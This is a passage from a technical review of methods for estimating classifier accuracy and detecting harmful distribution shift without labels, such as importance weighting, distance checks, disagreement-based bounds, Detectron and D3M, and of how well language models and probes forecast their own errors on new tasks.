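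They tested the method on digits and on photographs of office objects. MNIST and USPS are collections of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The table gives the calibration error on the new population, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Shift | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighted scaling | Weighted scaling and new features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
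| USPS to MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST to USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera photographs to Amazon pictures | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone greatly improved calibration in the first row, left it worse than ordinary scaling did in the next two, and had almost no effect in the last. In the shift from MNIST to SVHN, most weights were close to zero, so the temperature depended on a few images and the result varied widely between runs. A low effective sample size would have indicated this problem in advance.

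Park and colleagues also report how much of each calibration error came from overconfidence. In the last row, all 65.9 points did. The network's average confidence after weighted scaling would have suggested an accuracy of about 96% on the Amazon pictures, but it was right on only 30% of them. Training the new features reduced the error, but features that make two populations look alike may discard a difference that affects the error rate, such as the one between mild and severe cases.

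In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind, PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation), for yes-or-no classifiers on tabular data. It needs the model's answers and scores but not the model itself. PAPE recalibrates the scores on validation data weighted to resemble the current inputs, then uses the resulting probabilities in place of the missing labels. A "yes" answer with a recalibrated probability of 75% counts as 0.75 of a true positive and 0.25 of a false positive. These fractions add up to the expected number of right and wrong answers of each type, which can be used to estimate accuracy or any other measure based on those counts.

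Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on the measure. In the earlier clinic example, fever becomes more common while p(y|x) stays fixed. Of 1,000 new patients, 780 have a fever, and the model predicts influenza for all of them. Each has a 75% chance of influenza, so the expected counts are 585 true positives and 195 false positives. The 220 patients without a fever each have a 12.5% chance, so the model is expected to miss 27.5 cases among them. The estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 77.75%, but the F1 score rises from 0.82 to 0.84 because the model catches a larger share of influenza cases.

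A multicalibrated estimate would not need this correction for the shifts that its class of weights covers. PAPE instead fits a new correction to each batch of inputs, so its estimate depends on how good the weights are for that batch.

In a conference presentation of PAPE, Kivimäki (2025) reports tests on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model from US census data. PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUROC among the methods compared. He notes that it is not guaranteed to work if p(y|x) changes or if test inputs fall outside the training support. The first condition is a serious restriction for this type of data, since most of the large accuracy drops in the WhyShift tests, many of them on census records, came from changes in p(y|x). The ranking also does not show that PAPE's errors were small enough for a particular use.

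### Rejecting distant inputs

Methods based on importance weights or confidence have no validation errors to rely on for inputs outside the training support. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, propose counting all such inputs as errors. They use the network's internal features to measure the average distance from each input to its 25 nearest training examples. A test input fails this distance check if it lies farther away than 99% of the validation inputs. The estimated accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass both the distance check and ATC's confidence threshold.

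In the earlier example where a tenth of the test inputs were of an entirely new kind, the forecast error rate would be at least 16.75%, the top of the possible range, if the check caught all of them. Even without a shift, about 1% of inputs fail the distance check by design, so the forecast error rate can be up to one percentage point too high.

Roschewitz and Glocker evaluated 18 to 259 models on each task. The table gives the mean error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for six of the shifts. The last column gives the error when each class has its own distance limit.

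| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| New animal subtypes (Living-17) | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 7.2 | 9.1 |

Because the check can only lower the accuracy estimate, the large improvements in the first two rows mean that ATC had mostly overestimated accuracy there, by more than 30 points on average for the digits. The check made the estimates worse on the wildlife data. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this to the validation set, which lacked some of the animal classes and so led to poor distance limits. They also warn that the check can reject too many inputs under extreme shifts such as those in PACS.

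This method uses OOD detection as part of an error forecast, so it has the usual weakness of OOD detection: an input can be far from the training data and still be easy for the model. Roschewitz and Glocker accept this, arguing that a false alarm which prompts an audit is better than false confidence. A user can see how much a forecast depends on the distance check by counting the inputs that fail only that check. If they make up a large share, labelling a few dozen of them will show whether the model gets them wrong.

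### The spread of predicted classes

A model may confidently assign most unfamiliar inputs to a few classes. This pattern is visible in the predictions for the whole sample but not in the confidence scores for single inputs. Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the model's predicted probabilities with the class shares in training, and estimates the error as the smallest change to the predictions that would make them match those shares. If half of the training images show cats but the model confidently labels 70% of the new ones as cats, COT estimates an error rate of 20%.

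COT assumes that the true class shares have not changed. If 70% of the new images do show cats, all the answers could be right. In Roschewitz and Glocker's tests, COT's estimates were off by 12.6 points on PACS, half the error of ATC with the distance check, but by 31.7 points on ImageNet-A.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare 12 measures of confidence, of dispersity (how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes) or of both. The nuclear norm did best overall. To compute it, they arrange the predicted probabilities in a matrix P, with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the k classes, and add up the matrix's singular values:

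score = ‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) × n)

With four inputs and two classes, the score is 1 if the model assigns two inputs to each class with full confidence. It falls to 0.71 if the model assigns all four to the same class with full confidence, and to 0.5 if it gives each class a 50% probability for every input. Average confidence is 100% in the first two cases.

Deng and colleagues tested how well a straight line fits the relationship between each measure and a network's true accuracy across many corrupted test sets. Over four groups of datasets, the average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC and 0.86 for average confidence. ATC was slightly better on images with simulated three-dimensional effects such as fog, but for one network on ordinary corruptions its R² was only 0.41, compared with 0.97 for the nuclear norm.

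A score can have a high R² without giving the right accuracy. The nuclear norm has to be converted into a percentage with a fitted line, which requires labelled test sets with a range of accuracies. Deng and colleagues fit the line on corrupted copies of the original images and show that several real collections lie close to it. ATC needs no such line, an advantage that R² does not measure.

Unequal classes also lower the nuclear norm, even when every answer is right. In tests with artificially unbalanced classes, it was reliable when the rarest class was at least 40% as frequent as the most common, and less reliable below that. Average confidence and DoC remained reliable at every level of imbalance. Sepsis occurs in a few per cent of patients, so the nuclear norm is a poor choice for a sepsis model unless the developer corrects for the expected share of each class.

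### Comparisons in 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these methods on 18 image settings and adds another, FRAP (fused reference alignment prediction). FRAP uses an outside model, such as CLIP, trained on a much broader range of images. It rescales that model's probabilities to match the tested model's overall confidence, then averages the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. It scores each input by how well the tested model's prediction agrees with this average, then converts the scores to an error rate using a threshold set as in ATC.

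The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points and omits methods based on disagreement between models. COTT is a version of COT that uses a threshold. Importance weighting is again the confidence-based version.

| Method | Average of 18 settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 23.6 (Living-17) |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 22.4 (Living-17) |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 22.1 (Living-17) |
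| ATC | 8.5 | 19.5 (corrupted CIFAR-100) |
| COT | 7.7 | 13.9 (Living-17) |
| COTT | 6.7 | 13.8 (MNIST) |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 (MNIST) |

No method was best in every setting. COTT and FRAP with CLIP each had the lowest error in six settings, and on MNIST plain DoC beat both by more than 10 points. FRAP's small lead should not count for much. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random predictions, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, still below ATC's, so part of its advantage over ATC does not come from the outside model's knowledge. Their lowest average error, 5.7 points, came from using SigLIP with its original scaling as the outside model, and they leave open how to choose an outside model in advance.

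Results for the same method also vary between studies. On shifted versions of MNIST, Garg and colleagues found average errors of 14.8 points for AC and 2.4 for ATC after temperature scaling. Li and colleagues, who used a different type of network and included copies saved at different stages of training, found 2.0 for AC and 10.3 for ATC. A published error is therefore a weak guide to how well a method will work on another model, even on a familiar dataset.

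None of these comparisons settles the overall ranking either. The comparison by Li and colleagues leaves out the distance check, the nuclear norm and PAPE, and covers only images. Its lowest average errors are around 6 points, which is worse than the average error of about 4 points or less expected from labelling 100 randomly chosen inputs.

### Testing an estimator on labelled data

A developer can test a confidence method before relying on it by weighting labelled validation cases to resemble the new inputs, then comparing the weighted forecast with the weighted error rate. In the running example, the model with 7.5% of each kind of input below the ATC threshold still has 7.5% below it after weighting, so ATC forecasts a 7.5% error rate, but the weighted error rate is 15%. The difference shows that the forecast is wrong without requiring any new labels. The test works only if p(y|x) is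 fixed and the effective sample size is large enough, and it cannot check inputs outside the training support.

If the validation data comes from several hospitals or years, the developer can also treat one hospital or year as the new population, hide its labels, forecast the model's accuracy on it, and then compare the forecast with the true accuracy. This test can include changes in p(y|x), which weighting cannot reproduce. But success on past shifts only supports forecasts for similar shifts, as the results for the fitted DoC on Living-17 show.

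Comparing two methods with different assumptions can provide a further check. If ATC forecasts a 7.5% error rate and importance weighting forecasts 15%, at least one is wrong, and the user should find out which before acting on either. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a change in p(y|x) can mislead both methods in the same way. The alarm described earlier, based on 100 labelled cases from the new population, can also detect such a change.

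## Disagreement between models as a sign of harm

Most of the accuracy estimates so far use a single model's scores, so they fail when that model is confidently wrong. Another approach compares the answers of several models. Models trained with different random starting points or network designs do equally well on held-out data but may give different answers on other data. Their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, requires no labels, so a hospital can measure it as soon as it has new patient records.

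### The argument and its premises

The argument that disagreement is a sign of harm has three premises:

1. Several models fit the training data equally well.
2. Where two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong.
3. The right answers resemble those of one of these models, in the test population as well as in training.

Write D_q(f, h) for the disagreement rate of models f and h on the test population. Model f can be wrong on an input only if h is also wrong there or gives a different answer, so

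err_q(f) ≤ D_q(f, h) + err_q(h)

If an alternative model h is almost always right, the error rate of f can be only slightly higher than the rate at which f and h disagree. A developer doesn't know which alternative is most accurate, so a cautious forecast of f's error rate uses the one that disagrees with f the most.

This reasoning distinguishes the two shifts that a distance measure could not. When the training data come from the outer quarters of the range, models with boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75 agree on every training input but disagree on half of the test inputs. When the training data come from the middle, all the well-fitted models also agree at the unfamiliar edges, where errors are rare.

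However, disagreement can signal harm only if the trained models actually differ. Networks trained in the same way may all place the boundary near 0.5 and agree throughout the gap. Unpredictable labels near the boundary would still raise their error rate, but disagreement between the models' fixed predictions does not measure that kind of uncertainty.

When two models disagree on an input that has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore sets a lower limit on their average error rate. If they disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 15%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because both models can make the same mistake.

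### Models that share a shortcut

The next table applies this to the running example. Two models answer yes or no, and each has the example's error rates on common and rare inputs. So in every row, each model's overall error rate doubles in use.

| Overlap between the two models' errors | Disagreement in training | Disagreement in use |
|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same input | 15% | 30% |
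| Their errors are independent on each kind of input | 12.8% | 22.5% |
| A shared shortcut misleads both on 25% of rare inputs, and their other errors are independent | 9.5% | 9.4% |

In the last row, disagreement falls slightly even though the error rate doubles. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes this problem for spurious correlations, where models rely on a variable that merely accompanies the right answer. The models' errors are then no longer independent, so the models agree more often and estimates based on agreement systematically overestimate accuracy.

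Without a shift, the disagreement rate can be a good estimate of the error rate. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the finding that two networks trained identically except for their random seeds agree about as often as they are right. This follows if the ensemble is calibrated. Suppose 80% of networks label certain images as cats and the rest label them as dogs, and 80% of these images show cats and the rest show dogs. A random network is wrong 32% of the time, and two random networks also disagree 32% of the time. If only half of such images show cats in a new population, the error rate rises to 50% but disagreement stays at 32%.

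The survey describes self-training ensembles, which compare a model's answers with the majority vote of several auxiliary models over repeated rounds. The auxiliary models' answers on unlabelled test inputs become training labels for the next round, which is meant to make these models more accurate on the test population. Self-training takes more computation, and it may reinforce a shortcut that most of the auxiliary models share.

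### Training a critic to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for disagreement deliberately instead of relying on random seeds to produce it. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two models as the difference in their disagreement rate between the two populations:

Δ(f, h) = D_q(f, h) − D_p(f, h)

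If y\* is the true labelling, which gives the right answer to every input, a model's error rate is its disagreement rate with y\*. Therefore

err_q(f) = err_p(f) + Δ(f, y\*)

The last term is the accuracy loss. It cannot be measured without test labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second model, the critic, to agree with f on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. They then measure the discrepancy between f and the critic on held-out inputs and add it to the training error. They assume that the true labelling has no larger a discrepancy with f than the critic does:

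Δ(f, y\*) ≤ Δ(f, critic)

With n_p labelled inputs from training and n_q unlabelled test inputs, they prove that if this assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

err_q(f) ≤ measured training error + measured Δ(f, critic) + √((1/n_q + 4/n_p) × ln(1/δ)/2)

The last term is a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 inputs from each population and δ = 1%, it is 10.7 percentage points.

The bound depends on which critics the developer allows, because an unrestricted critic measures only the size of the shift. In the running example, the true discrepancy is 7.5 points, so the assumption holds if the critic's discrepancy is at least that large. A critic that could recognise every rare input would disagree with the model on all of them, and they make up 10% of the training population and 40% of the test population. Its discrepancy would be 30 points, giving a bound of 7.5% + 30% = 37.5%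 before the sampling margin, compared with a true error rate of 15%. In the harmless shift from morning to evening cases, a critic could disagree on every evening case. Its discrepancy would be 45 points and the bound 52.5%, although the error rate stays at 7.5%.

To avoid this, Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics that take the network's internal features or its logits as input. They argue that if every simple labelling consistent with the training data implies a low error rate, the error rate is more likely to be low than the true labelling is to be very complicated. This is plausible for networks whose features already contain the information the task requires. But if the features do not distinguish severe cases from mild ones, a linear critic cannot distinguish them either. The assumption can also fail when p(y|x) changes. If only the definition of sepsis changes, every critic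 has a discrepancy of zero, however much the error rate changes.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, with δ set to 1%. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which are designed to make the features of the two populations hard to tell apart. A forecast is safe if the true error rate does not exceed it.

| Method | Average distance from the true error (points) | Safe forecasts | Average overestimate of accuracy when unsafe (points) |
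|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Critic using features | 28.1 | 100% | None |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic using logits, without the sampling margin | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

With the critic using logits, the bound held at almost exactly the guaranteed rate, but it was loose. A model with a true error rate of 15% would get a bound of about 30% on average, which might lead a hospital to reject a usable model. Small samples caused part of the looseness. Some test sets had only 68 images, for which the sampling margin alone is at least 18 percentage points.

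Rosenfeld and Garg also tried making ATC more conservative by adding a fixed margin, chosen using the other datasets. They aimed for 95% of forecasts to be safe and got 94.4%, with the same average error as the critic using logits. The critic's clearest advantage was in the unsafe cases, where the adjusted ATC still overestimated accuracy by 8.8 points on average.

For domain-adversarial networks, only 75% of the forecasts from logits were safe. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected failures because domain-adversarial training limits how much a critic can disagree with the model on one population while agreeing with it on the other.

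A bound can hold even if its assumption is false, so they also used the test labels to check the assumption directly. Among shifts with at least 500 test images, they confirmed it with near certainty in 56% of cases when critics used features and 26% when critics used logits. The other cases were undecided. A developer cannot run this check without labels, and success on these images does not show that the assumption would hold for hospital records.

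### Agreement on the line

Disagreement among many models can also help estimate the linear trend between their accuracies on two populations. This normally requires test labels, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that for neural networks, the agreement rates of pairs of models often lie on nearly the same line, so unlabelled inputs are enough to fit it.

They first convert each rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, because this makes the relationship straighter. The two lines are

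Φ⁻¹(agreement_q) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement_p) + b

Φ⁻¹(accuracy_q) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy_p) + b

A developer estimates a and b from the agreement of many pairs of networks, then applies them to a network's accuracy on held-out training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original data, this line gives a forecast of 88.6%, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted to labelled accuracies.

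ALine-D, the version Baek and colleagues prefer, also uses each network's agreement with the others on the test inputs. It needs at least three networks, but these can be copies saved during a single training run. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, and the R² of the agreement line.

| Shift | R² | ALine-D | ATC | Raw agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
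| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Accuracy also departed from a linear trend on the tissue slides and wildlife photographs, so a developer could have taken a low R² for agreement as a warning, without any labels. ATC has no such check. Baek and colleagues report that ALine-D beat the other methods even on these two shifts, but on the wildlife photographs simple average confidence was slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points.

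A straight agreement line can still give a poor forecast, because the accuracy line may be different. On CIFAR-10.2, another new version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line was almost perfectly straight, but its slope was 0.839, while the accuracy line's slope was 0.768. The slopes and intercepts of the two lines also did not match for models other than neural networks, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods.

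*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) finds the same kind of mismatch in a theoretical study of random features models, a simplified kind of network in which training changes only the last layer. Whether disagreement follows a line depends on the number of parameters and on which sources of randomness the two models share. Even when the disagreement and error lines have the same slope, their intercepts can differ. If the intercept were 0.2 too high, a developer would forecast 88% accuracy when the true accuracy was 83.5%, and could not detect the error from the agreement rates alone.

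*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. Models fine-tuned from the same foundation model start with the same features, so they may share more errors than networks trained separately. The method may also be less reliable on tabular data, because the accuracy line was weak in the WhyShift tests for shifts that mainly changed p(y|x), and many models for tables are not neural networks.

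### Detectron

Some users need an alarm rather than an accuracy estimate. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose Detectron, which measures how easily new models can learn to disagree with the deployed one:

1. Train a model of the same type to give the right answers on the training data but to disagree with the deployed model on a small batch of test inputs.
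2. Set aside the test inputs on which it disagrees, and train another model to disagree on the rest. Repeat for up to five models.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with batches of held-out training inputs in place of the test inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the test batch is higher than in 95% of the held-out batches.

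The method needs the held-out batches because a flexible model can also learn to disagree on some familiar inputs. To keep the new models accurate, Ginsberg and colleagues give each of the m test inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. In tests on CIFAR-10.1, the new models tended to disagree first on images that the deployed model had misclassified.

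A variant that uses the entropy of the averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate was usually at least as sensitive. Both versions require the training data and further training for each batch they check. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the training data leaves the chosen type of model underspecified.

The theorem behind Detectron links higher disagreement to covariate shift, not to a loss of accuracy. The main experiments test Detectron only on shifts that reduce accuracy, so they measure how often it detects harmful shifts but not how often it flags harmless ones.

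### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which is designed to ignore harmless shifts and to work without retraining or stored training data. D3M uses a network with a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a distribution over the logits for each input instead of a single set of logits.

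To calibrate the monitor, the developer draws a batch of held-out training inputs. The network's base answer to each input is the most probable class after averaging over the distribution. D3M then samples many alternative sets of answers for the batch, computes how often each set differs from the base answers, and records the highest of these disagreement rates. Repeating this for many batches shows how high the maximum usually gets without a shift. In use, D3M does the same for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the maximum reaches a high quantile of the recorded values. For example, if the 90% quantile is 22%, a batch of 50 triggers an alarm when any sampled set differs from the base answers on at least 11 inputs.

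Changing only the last layer gives little variety in the answers, so Nguyen and colleagues add some by sampling each answer from the predicted class probabilities. As a result, D3M partly measures ordinary confidence. If the logits never varied and the temperature were 1, the sampled answers would differ from the base answers at an average rate of one minus the network's average confidence. This could help D3M detect inputs whose answers are unpredictable, but D3M may miss confident mistakes.

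The table gives the share of harmful shifts detected with 50 test inputs. The Camelyon17 slides and the UCI Heart records come from different hospitals. The classifier-based shift test trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs.

| Method | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | UCI Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
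| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Classifier-based shift test | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The shift test did very well on the heart records but no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. Both versions of Detectron detected most of the harmful shifts on all three datasets.

This comparison makes D3M look somewhat better than it should. Nguyen and colleagues ran D3M with a 10% false alarm rate, but their figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues had published for a 5% rate. The comparison also omits the entropy version of Detectron, which had the highest detection rate on all three datasets. D3M's detection rate on UCI Heart varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a hospital that trained its monitor once could get one that performs much worse than the average. D3M's main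 advantage is therefore that it is simpler to run and takes less computation, since it needs only the network and the recorded disagreement rates.

### Harmless and harmful shifts at a hospital

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on patients from before 2018 and monitored it in half-year periods after that. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods. In a second test, they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

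The test over time is more informative than the age test, because all the methods detected the age shift, including those that ignore accuracy. It is direct evidence that D3M can avoid raising an alarm when a shift is harmless, but it covers one gradual change at one type of hospital service. A larger harmless shift, such as the move from morning to evening cases, would be a harder test.

### The guarantee against false alarms

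Nguyen and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version of D3M that answers yes-or-no questions. This version replaces sampling with a search through every "acceptable" model, meaning every model in a chosen class whose training error is no higher than the deployed model's. They assume that each input has a fixed right answer and that the class contains the true labelling.

The guarantee covers only shifts defined as non-deteriorating, in which no acceptable model disagrees with the deployed one more often in use than in training. Because this condition concerns disagreement rather than error, a harmless shift can violate it. In the morning-and-evening example, the deployed model's errors make up 7.5% of the training population. An acceptable model could correct all of them and make the same number of new errors, all on evening cases. It would then disagree with the deployed model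 on 15% of training inputs, the most that any acceptable model can. Evening cases become twice as common in use, so its disagreement would rise to 22.5%. With enough inputs, the idealised D3M would raise an alarm even though the deployed model's error rate is still 7.5%, and this would not count as a false alarm under the theory's definition.

The example requires a model class flexible enough to treat evening cases differently. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that for very complex classes, most shifts count as deteriorating. With simpler classes, the guarantee covers more harmless shifts, but the class is less likely to contain the true function.

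For the shifts it covers, the false alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−n ε₀² + d))

where α is the chosen rate, n is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a margin on the training error, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The second term is negligible only if n ε₀² is well above d. Ignoring constants, a linear model with 100 input variables (d = 101) and a margin of 5 percentage points would need more than 40,000 training examples. A class with a VC dimension of one million would need more than 400 million, so the formula gives no useful limit for most large networks.

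Nguyen and colleagues also try to connect disagreement to harm. If the true model belongs to the class, any rise in error means that at least one acceptable model, the true one, disagrees more often with the deployed model. Their lemma for the converse, that more disagreement implies more error, requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits the size of the shift and ε is the training error. But their proof also relies on no disagreement rate changing by more than κ between the two populations. The required rise is therefore impossible whenever κ is above zero, so the lemma never applies to an actual shift.

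The version of D3M that a hospital would run samples answers instead of searching, and some samples may correspond to unacceptable models. Calibration still controls its false alarms when nothing has changed, because a new batch is then like the held-out ones. The evidence about false alarms under harmless shifts comes from tests, such as the one on hospital records, rather than from the theorem.

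## Whether language models can forecast their own failures on new tasks

A large language model (LLM) writes text in response to prompts, which may include trivia questions, school mathematics and requests to repair software. Developers can test the model on only some of these tasks before release. An error forecast fitted to the tested tasks is useful for other tasks only if it remains accurate on them.

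### When a change of prompts is covariate shift

For an LLM, the input x is everything the model receives before it answers, including system instructions, earlier messages and attached documents. An agent (an LLM that acts through software tools) also receives the results of its actions, so its success depends on the state of the code or website it works on. A new mix of inputs is a covariate shift if the right answer to each input stays the same. The model must stay the same too, because an update changes r(x).

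Questions whose answers depend on the date break the condition that p(y|x) stays fixed. The right answer to "Who won the last World Cup?" changes every few years, while a model without internet access keeps giving the old one. Adding the date to the prompt makes p(y|x) stable again, but every future date then lies outside the support of the training population.

Questions whose correct answer depends on the user cause a similar problem. Suppose a model always answers "911" when someone asks which number to call in an emergency, and this is wrong for 10% of the people who ask. If the developer launches the product in more countries, the same answer could become wrong for 60%, with no change in the prompt or the model. The user's country is a missing variable, like severity in the hospital example.

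Switching from trivia to mathematics can leave the right answer to each question unchanged, but few mathematics problems resemble trivia questions. The support condition then fails, so reweighting the trivia questions cannot correct the forecast. Most of the experiments below therefore test extrapolation to new kinds of input.

### Forecasts, stated confidence and probes

A model can be trained to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and calculated the share that were right. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. They call this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". P(IK) depends on the whole prompt. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in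 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when they added an encyclopaedia article containing the answer. A simpler method is to ask the model to state its chance of being right as a percentage.

After a model answers a question, a developer can measure its confidence by showing it the answer and asking whether the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to "true" as the measure of confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, but including 20 examples improved the calibration.

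A probe is a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The LLM itself stays unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, record the activations h at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. They average them separately over questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. If d is the difference between the two averages and m is their midpoint, the score for a new question is

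score = (h − m) · d / ‖d‖

Researchers mostly evaluate these forecasts with AUROC, which measures only how well the forecasts rank errors relative to correct answers. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every question scores 0.25.

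### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), once on trivia alone and once on the first four tasks in the table. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
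| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The forecast trained on trivia still ranked arithmetic questions well by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, with a higher AUROC than on trivia. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the forecast trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, both its ranking and its calibration were poor. It gave low probabilities to almost every item and did much worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

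Most of the trivia-trained forecasts would have underestimated accuracy on new tasks. But on GSM8K, which neither version was trained on, training on four tasks instead of one turned underconfidence into overconfidence. The more varied training improved how the forecasts ranked GSM8K questions, but it didn't make the direction of the remaining error predictable.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues repeated the test from trivia with probes on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the probes with the confidence each model stated when asked and with an assessor, a classifier that received a numerical summary of the question's text but no information from inside the model. The table shows the mean AUROC across the six models.

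| Test task | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was slightly better on trivia but lost most of its advantage over chance elsewhere, and on simple arithmetic it tended to rank errors in the wrong order. Clues in the wording of trivia questions evidently did not carry over to other tasks. The probes transferred well to short questions, but not to GSM8K. Some individual results differed from the averages. For example, for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence beat the probe on simple arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84.

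Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. But the same probes, trained on trivia, did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty may instead lie in problems that take several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K itself ranked its errors reasonably well, so the activations contain relevant information that the trivia direction does not capture. The scores are not probabilities, so these results don't show whether a forecast of accuracy would be too high or too low.

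Assessors did no better in a larger test. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained 12 assessors for each of 41 LLMs on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. Even on held-out MMLU-Pro questions, most assessors were close to chance and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The paper's main measure is the share of questions a user can keep while holding their error rate below a limit, such as 20%. The shares were lower on BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where different LLM-assessor pairs did best.

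Some of that drop may be due to the LLMs' own accuracy on the new tasks, which also affects the measure. The shares overstate what a user could achieve, because finding the right cut-off requires the test labels. On a new task, the user would have to reuse a cut-off from the old one, which would keep the error rate below 20% only if a given forecast still corresponded to the same error rate.

### From one kind of code to another

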